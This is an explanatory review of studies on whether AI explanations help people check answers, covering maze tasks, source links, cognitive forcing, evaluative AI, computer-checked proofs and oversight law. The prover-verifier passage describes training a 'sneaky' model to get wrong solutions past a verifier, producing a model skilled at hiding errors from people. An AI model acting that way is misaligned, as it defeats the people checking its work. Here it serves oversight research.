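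Fok and Weld compare the drawn route to a certificate, the term for a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to one of these yes-or-no problems, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. One such problem is whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. A network of 100 points has 3¹⁰⁰ possible colourings, a number with 48 digits, but a computer can check one colouring by looking at each link once. Mazes are much easier for computers than this, so the comparison is really about people, who can trace a line through a large maze much faster than they can find a route.

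A valid route proves that the maze has a way out, but a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove there is none, because the AI may have missed a different route. In that case, the person has to search the whole maze. Fok and Weld think an explanation can help without settling every case. They think even a line covering 90% of the route would probably save enough effort to be useful.

A small change to the question can make the same explanation useless. Suppose the maze has three exits and the person must decide which is closest to the start. The AI names one and draws a route to it. The person can see that the route is valid, but must still solve the maze for the other two exits to know whether either is closer. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not produce complementary performance, and that drawing the shortest routes to all three exits would. They tested neither prediction.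 Even with all three routes drawn, the person could not be sure that each was the shortest unless the maze had only one route to each exit.

### Highlighted words

Whether an explanation allows checking depends on more than its format. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the words that say so in a biography. A reader who trusts the biography can check the answer from those words alone. In another example, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that most influenced it. The review praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted phrases don't show what the rest of the review says, so the reader has to read all of it to check the answer, just as they would to classify it without the AI.

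Fok and Weld call the film review a case of "plausible but wrong", in which the AI makes a mistake for a believable reason. They think this is common, and that explanations seldom expose an error plainly. Even when an explanation is clearly faulty, the answer may be "right for the wrong reason". If an AI supports a diagnosis of lung cancer by highlighting a mark outside the lung, the patient may still have cancer, and a doctor who rejects the diagnosis because of its explanation could miss it. To avoid that mistake, the doctor must examine the scan from the beginning. Ferrario and Loi imagine a dermatologist in the same position, who ignores an AI because the pixels that most influenced it lie far from the lesion.

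Fok and Weld also conclude that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. An AI could guess that a maze has a way out, and a separate program could draw the route. The drawing would be unfaithful to how the AI reached its answer, but anyone could use it to check that answer. A full list of the weights in a large linear model is faithful, but no reader could use it to verify a prediction. This is compatible with Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about the judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation, because the judge has no way to check whether a defendant will reoffend.

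### The record of 29 tasks

Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 tasks from published experiments, classified by whether the explanations allowed verification and whether people and the AI achieved complementary performance:

| | Complementary performance | No complementary performance | Complementary performance, but also without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explanation allowed verification** | 5 | 0 | 0 |
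| **Explanation did not allow verification** | 0 | 21 | 3 |

The five successes involved trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that people answered while interacting with a language model. The three doubtful cases were the two tasks in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and an image classification task. People also achieved complementary performance in these three when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

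The two classifications match perfectly. A random pick of five of the 29 tasks would select exactly the five successes about once in 119,000 tries, so luck is a poor explanation. But the tasks also differed in other ways. The table lists feature attributions for 19 of the 21 failures and for none of the five successes. At least six of the failures involved forecasts, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, while all the successes involved questions with settled answers. The table is therefore also consistent with two narrower claims, that feature attributions don't help people make decisions and that explanations don't help with forecasts.

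### The cost of checking

Even an explanation that allows checking helps only people who check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they would gain from a right answer, and accept the AI's answer when engaging isn't worth it. An explanation can change that choice by making the answer easier to check.

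They tested this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the route in its explanation went through a wall. Drawing the route on the maze made no detectable difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in large ones, where solving the maze alone took much more effort. Describing the same route in words ("left, up, right") did not reduce overreliance. Participants had to follow the directions step by step through the maze, which saved them little work.

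In an exploratory test, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The group was small, and the blue line was in effect an error alarm. A program that can detect an illegal move could withhold the answer instead. A computer can do checks this mechanical, so people are more useful for checks that need judgment.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In the last study, participants could trade part of a 100-credit reward for help, and they gave up about 19 more credits for a drawn route than for written directions.

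A simple inequality captures the trade-off. Checking is worthwhile when

$$p \times v > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the check prevents an error, $v$ is what avoiding the error is worth to the person, and $c$ is the effort that the check takes. If an AI is wrong one time in five and a right answer earns 50 cents, a perfect check is worth up to ten cents of effort. If the AI is wrong one time in 100, the same check is worth half a cent. As systems become more accurate, checks therefore have to become cheaper if people are to keep making them. The value $v$ is also the value to the person who checks, which may be small when somebody else would suffer from the mistake.

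This account explains why an explanation can allow checking and still fail to help. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that in most earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. However, their own experiments used ideal explanations, which exposed every error. They say they do not know whether their results extend to tasks without a certain answer, or to the usual kind of highlighting, which gives only part of a model's reasons.

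### Who decided what allowed checking?

A stronger test of Fok and Weld's theory would have had people classify the explanations without knowing the experiments' results, but Fok and Weld describe no such procedure. People who know that an explanation helped may find it easier to see how someone could have used it to check the answer.

One of the 21 failures shows how much depends on this judgment. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Human writers had prepared an argument for each answer, supported by quotations that readers could click on to see in the story. These links seem to allow checking, yet Fok and Weld classify the explanation as one that does not. People did better with the quotations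 than with the story alone, but adding the arguments did not help further. The result supports the idea behind the theory, since readers were helped by the part of the explanation they could check. But it also shows that a yes-or-no label for a whole explanation can hide differences between its parts.

Not all of the successes are clear either. González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) studied the Wikipedia task in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*. They asked people to accept or reject an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. People judged 57.2% correctly when they heard only the answer, 68.1% when they also heard the AI's confidence, and 77.6% when they could read a supporting passage as well. The passage also reduced the share of wrong answers they accepted from 40% to 30%, which is good evidence that it helped them catch errors.

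The experiment by González and colleagues is not good evidence of complementary performance, because nobody in it answered the questions unaided. The AI's score of 50% is also a poor comparison, since rejecting a wrong answer is easier than finding the right one. People who heard only the answer and its confidence also beat the AI by that comparison, which is why Fok and Weld put three other tasks in a separate category. González and colleagues had also removed questions where the AI was right but the passage failed to support its answer, so participants rarely encountered answers that were right for the wrong reason.

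Readers of these passages still made mistakes that a careful check would have prevented. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the AI named Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a passage that described him as a Portuguese friar but did not mention adoption. Plausible but irrelevant evidence of this kind accounted for 60 to 65% of the errors people made with explanations. In another case, the AI gave 30 as the number of teams in baseball's National League. Many readers accepted this answer even though the passage showed that the 30 teams were split between two leagues of 15.

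*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the clearest success. People who chatted with an unreliable language model while answering difficult questions did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without it. But they could ask the model their own questions, so the experiment shows the value of a conversation rather than a fixed explanation.

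A measure proposed in 2026 could replace the yes-or-no label. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, score explanations by how well readers can judge answers with their help. They first collect judgments of the answers alone, which divide the answers into four groups: right answers that readers accepted or rejected, and wrong answers that readers accepted or rejected. Then readers judge the answers with explanations, and the score is the average share of correct judgments across the groups:

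$$v_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{right, accepted}} + v_{\text{right, rejected}} + v_{\text{wrong, accepted}} + v_{\text{wrong, rejected}}\right)$$

Because each group counts equally, someone who accepts every AI output scores only 0.5, no matter how accurate the AI is. Failing to catch errors therefore lowers the score even when average accuracy is high.

In a trial with 19 students and 40 competition mathematics problems, the students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one. The gap was four judgments out of 152, so the explanations made little difference to students who could already solve many of the problems. Language models that had to judge answers without first working through the problem improved from 55.0% to 84.8% when they saw the same explanations. Whether an explanation allows checking therefore depends partly on what the reader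 could do without it.

Zhu and colleagues also used language models as readers to compare explanations from seven models. The more accurate models tended to have lower scores, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to recognise. This is a reason not to expect explanations to become easier to check as AI improves, although the finding still needs confirmation with human readers.

Even this measure would not make Fok and Weld's theory easy to test, because it comes close to measuring success. People who can tell right answers from wrong ones will make better decisions, and Fok and Weld admit that their theory may seem self-evident. Researchers could learn more by predicting the results from something they can measure beforehand. They could time one group solving a set of problems and another checking the explanations. The theory would then predict that explanations help a third group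 most on the problems where checking saved the most time.

### The logic questions

Cohen and colleagues' 2026 experiment with law school admission questions is a useful test because it came after the theory. People who saw ChatGPT-5's rationales did better than the AI alone, although Fok and Weld had classified the rationales for the same kind of question in an earlier study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, as not allowing verification. Another group in the 2026 experiment saw the expert explanations from that earlier study and did worse than the AI alone.

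The low score with expert explanations fits the theory, but the high score with ChatGPT-5's rationales looks like a counterexample. A defender could reply that these rationales did allow checking, since they discussed every answer choice and a reader could test each step against the question. That may well be true, but if the only reason to call a rationale checkable is that it helped, no result could contradict the theory.

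Because the experiment had no unaided group, it also cannot show complementary performance. People who saw only the AI's answers did much worse than those who saw its rationales. This suggests that few people could have matched the rationale group on their own, but wrong advice may have lowered the scores of those who saw only answers. The safest conclusion is that Fok and Weld were wrong to treat rationales for logic questions as a single class. Some rationales help readers much more than others, and nobody has yet shown how much of the difference comes from being able to check them.

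### Forecasts and other uncertain decisions

Nobody can check in advance whether a borrower will repay a loan. Fok and Weld acknowledge that verification has limited value when chance or unrecorded factors partly determine the outcome. They compare such decisions to what psychologists who study groups call judgmental tasks, where the group can only try to agree because there is no solution to demonstrate. On a mathematical puzzle, by contrast, one member with the right answer can convince the others if they know enough to recognise a correct solution.

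People can still check some parts of a forecast. A loan officer can see whether the AI used the applicant's real income or counted the same debt twice. The officer can also look up how often similar forecasts came true. These checks don't verify the forecast, but they help the officer judge whether the AI is likely to do better than they would, which is the standard Fok and Weld themselves prefer for judging reliance.

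*Explanations are a Means to an End* uses this point to argue that the theory is too narrow. According to the paper, being verifiable is the same as being useful only when an explanation directly reveals the right answer. An explanation can also help by prompting people to make better use of what they already know. For example, a notice that an AI is unreliable for patients with a rare condition doesn't show whether a particular patient is ill, but it could lead a doctor to give more weight to their own examination.

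The paper values an explanation by how much it improves decisions on average. In its example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy, an invasive test for a disease. Ordering the biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if the patient is healthy. Not ordering it is worth a fixed amount $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The doctor should therefore order a biopsy when the probability of disease is above $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, an explanation that correctly moves the doctor's estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 improves the decision, even though the doctor still can't tell whether this patient has the disease.

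The paper also proves that a perfectly rational person who could see all the inputs and the AI's prediction would gain nothing from an explanation computed from them. A route drawn through a maze is an example, since the maze already contains everything needed to find the route. Such explanations help only because people find searching hard. The Wikipedia passages, however, gave readers facts they did not have. González and colleagues suggest that this is why their explanations worked when so many others had failed.

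One result in the paper's reanalysis of the fake hotel reviews seems to contradict Fok and Weld. Highlighting random words raised people's accuracy by seven percentage points, compared with ten points for real feature attributions. Random highlighting cannot help people check the AI's answer, so it probably worked by making them follow the more accurate AI more often. If so, the result refutes the claim that an explanation is useful only when it allows checking, but not the narrower claim about complementary performance.

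### Repeated use

Fok and Weld limit their claim about faithfulness to a single decision, and they accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can do. Most people who use an AI at work consult it repeatedly. A lawyer might ask one to find the clause in a contract that answers a question. The AI guesses the answer from similar contracts, and a separate program then finds a clause that supports the guess. The lawyer checks the first 50 clauses, finds that all of them support the answers, and concludes that the AI reads contracts carefully. The lawyer may then trust it on an unusual contract, or on a question that no single clause can settle, where a guess from similar contracts is most likely to be wrong.

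The inequality for when checking is worthwhile shows the same danger. After 50 checks that find no errors, the lawyer's estimate of $p$, the chance of catching an error, will have fallen, and checking may no longer seem worthwhile. If the lawyer stops checking, they are relying on a belief about how the AI works, which may be false because of an unfaithful explanation.

The maze studies cannot show how serious this harm is. Vasconcelos and colleagues spread the AI's errors evenly over short, medium and long routes so that participants would not notice a pattern, and gave no feedback after the practice rounds. That was sensible in a study of effort, but it removed the patterns and feedback that people normally use to learn when a system fails. To measure the harm, researchers would have to give one group faithful explanations and another group unfaithful ones that were equally easy to check,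 then see which group noticed when the AI was given a kind of case it could not handle.

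## Explanation designs meant for checking

Some designs make an AI's answer easier to check, and others try to get people to check it. The simplest design is a list of sources under a chatbot's answer.

### Links and visible contradictions

Links let readers compare an AI's answer with what other people have written. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links on 308 people, who each answered eight hard yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta's answers were right half the time and came with a rationale, three links, both, or neither.

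| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Rationale | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Rationale and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Rationales made people accept more of both, while links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

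On yes-or-no questions, rejecting a wrong answer means finding the right one, so the formula for joint accuracy applies directly. If people behaved the same way regardless of the AI's accuracy, links alone would produce the most correct answers with an AI that is up to about 57% accurate. Above that, adding a rationale would raise average accuracy, but people would also accept more of the AI's wrong answers.

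Links only help fully if people open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Those who opened links spent about a minute longer on the question, but they may have been more careful to begin with, since they chose whether to click. They still accepted most of the wrong answers, although the links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or useless links might do harm, because some participants found an answer more credible just because it had links.

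Participants also preferred the less protective format. When Theta was wrong, they rated its justification 3.90 out of 7 if it gave only links and 5.44 if it also gave a rationale. A company that followed these ratings would add the rationale, and its users would probably miss more errors.

Three of the twelve rationales for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million of the continent's 430 million or so, or about half. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the rationale contained a contradiction and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance when ChatGPT wrote the text, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways too.

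Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. This would require almost no effort from readers, but it would catch only errors that produce contradictions. If a developer trained a model to write more consistent rationales without making its answers more accurate, readers would lose this warning.

### Evidence on the same screen

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made evidence easier to access. They asked 208 people to consider eight claims that an AI had fact-checked, half of them wrongly. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged this false, with 31% certainty. Participants could open two documents on the same screen, one of which showed that the claim came from a misquotation. According to the original text, a windmill on a good site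 could generate the energy used to build it in three years or less.

Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. One group saw a rationale for each verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third saw only the verdict and the certainty score.

About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. This is far more reading than in the experiment with links, and convenience is a likely reason. The tasks differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

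The explanations partly replaced reading the documents. In the group without explanations, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdicts. Overall, people used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones.

Warren and colleagues think explanations did not lead to overreliance because access to evidence let people judge the AI's output critically. The experiment can't establish this, because every group had the evidence. The figure of 35.7% is also hard to compare with results from other studies, because participants who doubted a verdict could ask for more research without penalty, whereas most experiments make people commit to an answer.

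The researchers first planned to ask participants whether each claim was true. In early sessions, participants given that question read the documents and largely ignored the AI. When the evidence is short and readily available, a reader may have little need for the AI's verdict, and the useful part of the system is its document search.

This approach depends heavily on which documents the system retrieves. If it retrieved only passages that supported its own mistake, readers could not use them to catch the mistake. Readers also need to know where a passage comes from. Warren and colleagues hid the sources so that participants' opinions of particular publishers would not affect the results, and some participants then took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

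### Clues in the question

Sometimes the reader already has the evidence, and an explanation only needs to point to it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI partners. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' suggestions, explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

One question was to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The first AI reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic error, and suggested carbon with 93% confidence. The second suggested nitrogen with 87% confidence. The players could work out which answer was right by counting, since boron is element 5, nitrogen is element 7 and fluorine is element 9.

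The teams' accuracy rose from 42.8% before they saw the suggestions to 81.7% afterwards. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs to follow would have scored 77.6%, so the teams achieved complementary performance.

Explanations seem to have played a small part in players' revisions. From recordings of the games, the researchers judged that players based 54.8% of their revisions on agreement between the AIs, 35.0% on their own knowledge and 4.4% on the explanations. But when an explanation cited specific clues from the question, players gave up wrong answers 12% more often. These explanations were not assigned at random, so the difference may arise because AIs that cite clues are better at answering.

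Gor and colleagues also compared the features of explanations that predicted correct answers with those that persuaded players. Coherent reasoning was a good sign that the AI was right, while players were drawn to quotations and to wording that resembled the question. Grounding in evidence was the only feature among the six best predictors of both correctness and persuasion. Designers therefore have good reason to ask for explanations that cite clues. But a model could learn to quote the question whether or not the quotation supports its answer, and players who like quotations might not notice.

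### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are interface features that interrupt people so that they think before accepting advice. Designers can add them without changing the AI's explanation. The idea came from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" serves the same purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs. People had to click to see the AI's suggestion in the first, give their own answer before seeing it in the second, and wait 30 seconds for it in the third. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. The AI was right 75% of the time, and when it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate.

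| | No AI | AI with plain explanations | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Found the right ingredient, all meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the AI when it was wrong** | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think recovered less than half of the accuracy they lost when the AI gave wrong advice, and it did not improve their overall accuracy. Since people corrected many more of the AI's errors but scored about the same overall, they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The figures imply that their accuracy on those meals fell from roughly 72% to 67%.

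Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than plain explanations (2.95 vs. 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less (3.72 vs. 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use them (3.62 vs. 3.78), but neither of these last two differences was statistically significant.

The paper nevertheless reports a trade-off between how much people like a design and how well they perform with it. That claim rests mainly on correlations. People who gave lower ratings for trust and preference did better when the AI was wrong. But someone who has just noticed several of the AI's mistakes has good reason to rate it lower, so the correlations don't show that an unpopular design improves performance.

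People who enjoy mental effort gained the most from the forcing designs, but rated them significantly lower on trust and liking than plain explanations. People who enjoy it less showed no such dislike. With the forcing designs, they got better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but not significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the replacement.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) extended trials of cognitive forcing to longer tasks. They gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft, and planted errors in three of the five tasks. Before judging the draft, one group answered short questions about what the plan assumed, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

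The group that answered questions about assumptions did significantly better only than the group that considered a changed step. It did not differ significantly from the control group, the comparison that matters for deciding whether to interrupt users at all. The abstract nevertheless describes the questions about assumptions as the most effective at reducing overreliance.

In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants, the questions about assumptions were associated with *less* accurate judgments than in the control group. This analysis also made the tasks with planted errors look easier than the others, although people had judged them less accurately. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. Until someone resolves this, the trial is weak evidence in either direction.

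Participants in the trial by Ghosh and colleagues found the combination of both exercises most helpful, though it did not significantly reduce their errors. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing made people rely more on automation, and notes that doctors who see too many warnings develop "alert fatigue". Interrupting people on every answer also wastes time when most answers are right. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the strongest interventions for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

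### Evidence without a recommendation

All these designs start from the AI's recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes dropping the recommendation. In this approach, evaluative AI, the system may rule out unlikely options, and the person decides which of the others to examine. The system then gives evidence for and against each one. A doctor might suspect a particular disease, ask what in the patient's record supports or contradicts it, and then ask the same about a rival diagnosis. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that does this for images of possible skin cancers.

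Palod and colleagues' arguments for and against an answer only partly address the problem of accepting it by default, because people still start with the AI's choice. Miller proposes giving no recommendation, so people have to compare the options. This should make it easier to notice when the evidence for the favoured option is weak.

Two trials in 2024 gave different results. In one, *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked people to use six features of a house to judge whether its price was low, medium or high. People who saw evidence for and against each option were more accurate, and relied on the AI less, than people who saw a recommendation or only an explanation. They also rejected slightly more good advice than people who saw a recommendation.

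Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, ran a larger test without success. Each of 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age, education and health. Kornowicz scored the estimates by the average squared distance from the truth:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

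Here $p_i$ is the estimate for person $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if that person earned more than the median and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

| What people saw | Score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
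| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The scores did not differ significantly, so evaluative AI may not be worse than the others. But people took longer with it than with a plain recommendation, and it showed no sign of a benefit. Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group opened the evidence in every round.

One difference between the trials is that Le and colleagues showed some of the evidence from the start. This can't fully explain the different results, because one of Kornowicz's groups saw all the evidence immediately and did not do significantly better than people without AI.

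The kind of evidence may matter more. Kornowicz used SHAP, which lists the facts that raised or lowered the model's estimate. Participants could read that a university degree counted in favour of a high income but could not check whether it should count for that much. They also seem to have relied on the list instead of thinking for themselves. When describing how they had decided, people without AI mentioned 3.1 facts on average, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative group. Both trials used members of the public, while Miller intended the approach for important decisions by people who know the subject and can form their own hypotheses.

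### Training a model to write checkable answers

The designs so far change only what people see. Developers can also train a model to produce answers that are easier to check. In a prover-verifier game, one model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker model (the verifier) tries to tell which are correct. The verifier stands in for a human reader, who would be too slow and expensive to use at every step of training.

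Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied this to school mathematics with models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. They call a prover checkable if it meets two conditions. Let $\pi(x)$ be the prover's solution to problem $x$, and let $v$ be 1 if the verifier accepts a solution and 0 if it rejects it. The first condition, completeness, is that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them:

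$$\text{correct}(x, \pi(x)) = v(x, \pi(x)) = 1$$

The second condition, soundness, is that no other prover $\pi'$ of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted:

$$\text{correct}(x, \pi'(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x, \pi'(x)) = 0$$

Real models meet these conditions only approximately, and training brings them closer over several rounds. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover then trains in two roles. In the "helpful" role it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convince it. The next verifier trains on the sneaky solutions, so tricks that worked in one round are less likely to work in the next.

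The sneaky role distinguishes this method from training on approval, which can reward a confident tone. It exposes the verifier to confident wrong answers throughout training, so a confident tone stops being a useful sign that an answer is correct.

When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get the right answer, people with limited time found its solutions hard to judge. As checkability training progressed, people became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though only a small model had acted as the verifier. They also became worse at judging the sneaky ones. The method therefore also produces a model skilled at hiding mistakes from people, which developers must keep under control.

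The other drawback is what the researchers call a "legibility tax". The checkable model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many more errors readers catch. Suppose readers accept 90% of right solutions from either model, but accept half of the wrong ones from the more accurate model and a tenth from the checkable one. In 100 problems, they would accept 72 right answers and 10 wrong ones from the more accurate model, and 54 right answers and 4 wrong ones from the checkable model.

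Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the legibility tax by splitting the work between two models. The solver learns only to be correct. The translator rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check and must keep the solver's answer. On school mathematics problems, the solver was correct 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game.

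The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also suggest that the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing its solution. A translation must reach the solver's answer, but it need not be faithful to the solver's reasoning. As Fok and Weld argue, this doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right.

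When the solver is wrong, the translator still has to make the best case for the wrong answer, so all the protection comes from the verifier, or from the person in its place. Most research on these games assumes that whoever does the checking does it correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead models a person who questions a fixed AI system and may accept a bad answer or reject a good one. It sets separate limits on these two kinds of mistake, which are the same two that the agreement and recovery rates measure.

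### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a program can replace the fallible checker. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published that month in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that he had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

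At ten seconds a line, reading all 17 million lines would take about 47,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work, so nobody could have read the whole proof by then. Yet mathematicians could be surer of it than of many proofs they had read closely, because neither fatigue nor good prose affects the checking program. A proof by an unreliable author, or by a model trained to deceive, has to pass the same check as any other.

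People still had some checking to do, but much less. Lean establishes that a proof supports the statement written in Lean. Somebody has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis, with the right definitions, and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions. They also have to trust the checking program, which is why independent checks were worth having.

The proof separates three things that an explanation often mixes together. The Lean code establishes *that* the hypothesis is true. A mathematician may also want to know *why* it is true, which means finding the main ideas among the millions of lines. The code need not show *how* Claude arrived at the proof. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported computer checks that confirmed both versions. The shorter one is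 no more correct than the original, but at the same pace a person could read it in about five weeks.

Few decisions can be checked this way, because few have a precise statement of what would make an answer correct. Programmers can sometimes prove that a program meets a specification, though the specification may omit something users need. Nobody can state in Lean what makes a treatment right for a particular patient. Verifying a proof also gives no assurance about the model's next output, so a developer looking for faults in the model still has to study the model.

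### Checking as a legal test

American law gives developers a reason to make medical software that clinicians can check. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software lets the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. Another is that it does not analyse medical images, so a program that reads chest X-rays cannot qualify, even if its explanations are good.

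In 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that makers describe in plain language how their software works, what data it was built on and how well it did in clinical tests. The FDA also doubted that software for urgent decisions could meet the condition that clinicians be able to review the basis for its recommendations, because they would have no time to do so. The agency revised its guidance in January 2026, but the condition is part of the statute.

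The condition concerns what the software enables and what its makers intend, and doesn't require evidence that clinicians review anything. A program that listed its sources under each recommendation might satisfy it even if most clinicians ignored the links, as most of Kim and colleagues' participants did.

The European Union's AI Act puts more emphasis on the person overseeing the system. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", which the Act describes as a tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight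 to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Under the Act, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Knowing about a bias does little to prevent it if checking still takes more effort than it seems to be worth. Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. For other high-risk systems, a provider could show that oversight works by planting errors among the outputs and counting how many the overseers catch. Neither the American condition nor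 Article 14 requires such a test.

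## Explanations for developers and auditors

Developers and auditors look for faults in a model, not just in one of its answers. They can run the model thousands of times, change its inputs and sometimes study its internal activity, so they should be able to learn more from an explanation than a doctor or loan officer can. In one well-known case, explanations helped them find a fault that years of ordinary testing had missed.

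### The watermark on the horse photographs

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who seemed to do arithmetic. In 1907, an investigation found that he was reading his examiner's body language. Researchers now call a model a Clever Hans predictor if it gets right answers by relying on a coincidence in its training data.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) describes a classifier trained to recognise objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs that researchers had long used to compare classifiers. The classifier did well on horses, but about a fifth of the horse photographs had a small tag near the bottom naming their source, and it had learned to rely on the tag. The test photographs had the same tags, so the test score did not reveal the fault.

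The researchers used a method called Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which works in four steps:

1. For each horse photograph, make a heatmap of the areas that counted towards the answer "horse".
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same size so that a computer can compare them.
3. Have the computer sort them into groups of similar heatmaps.
4. Look at a few examples from each group.

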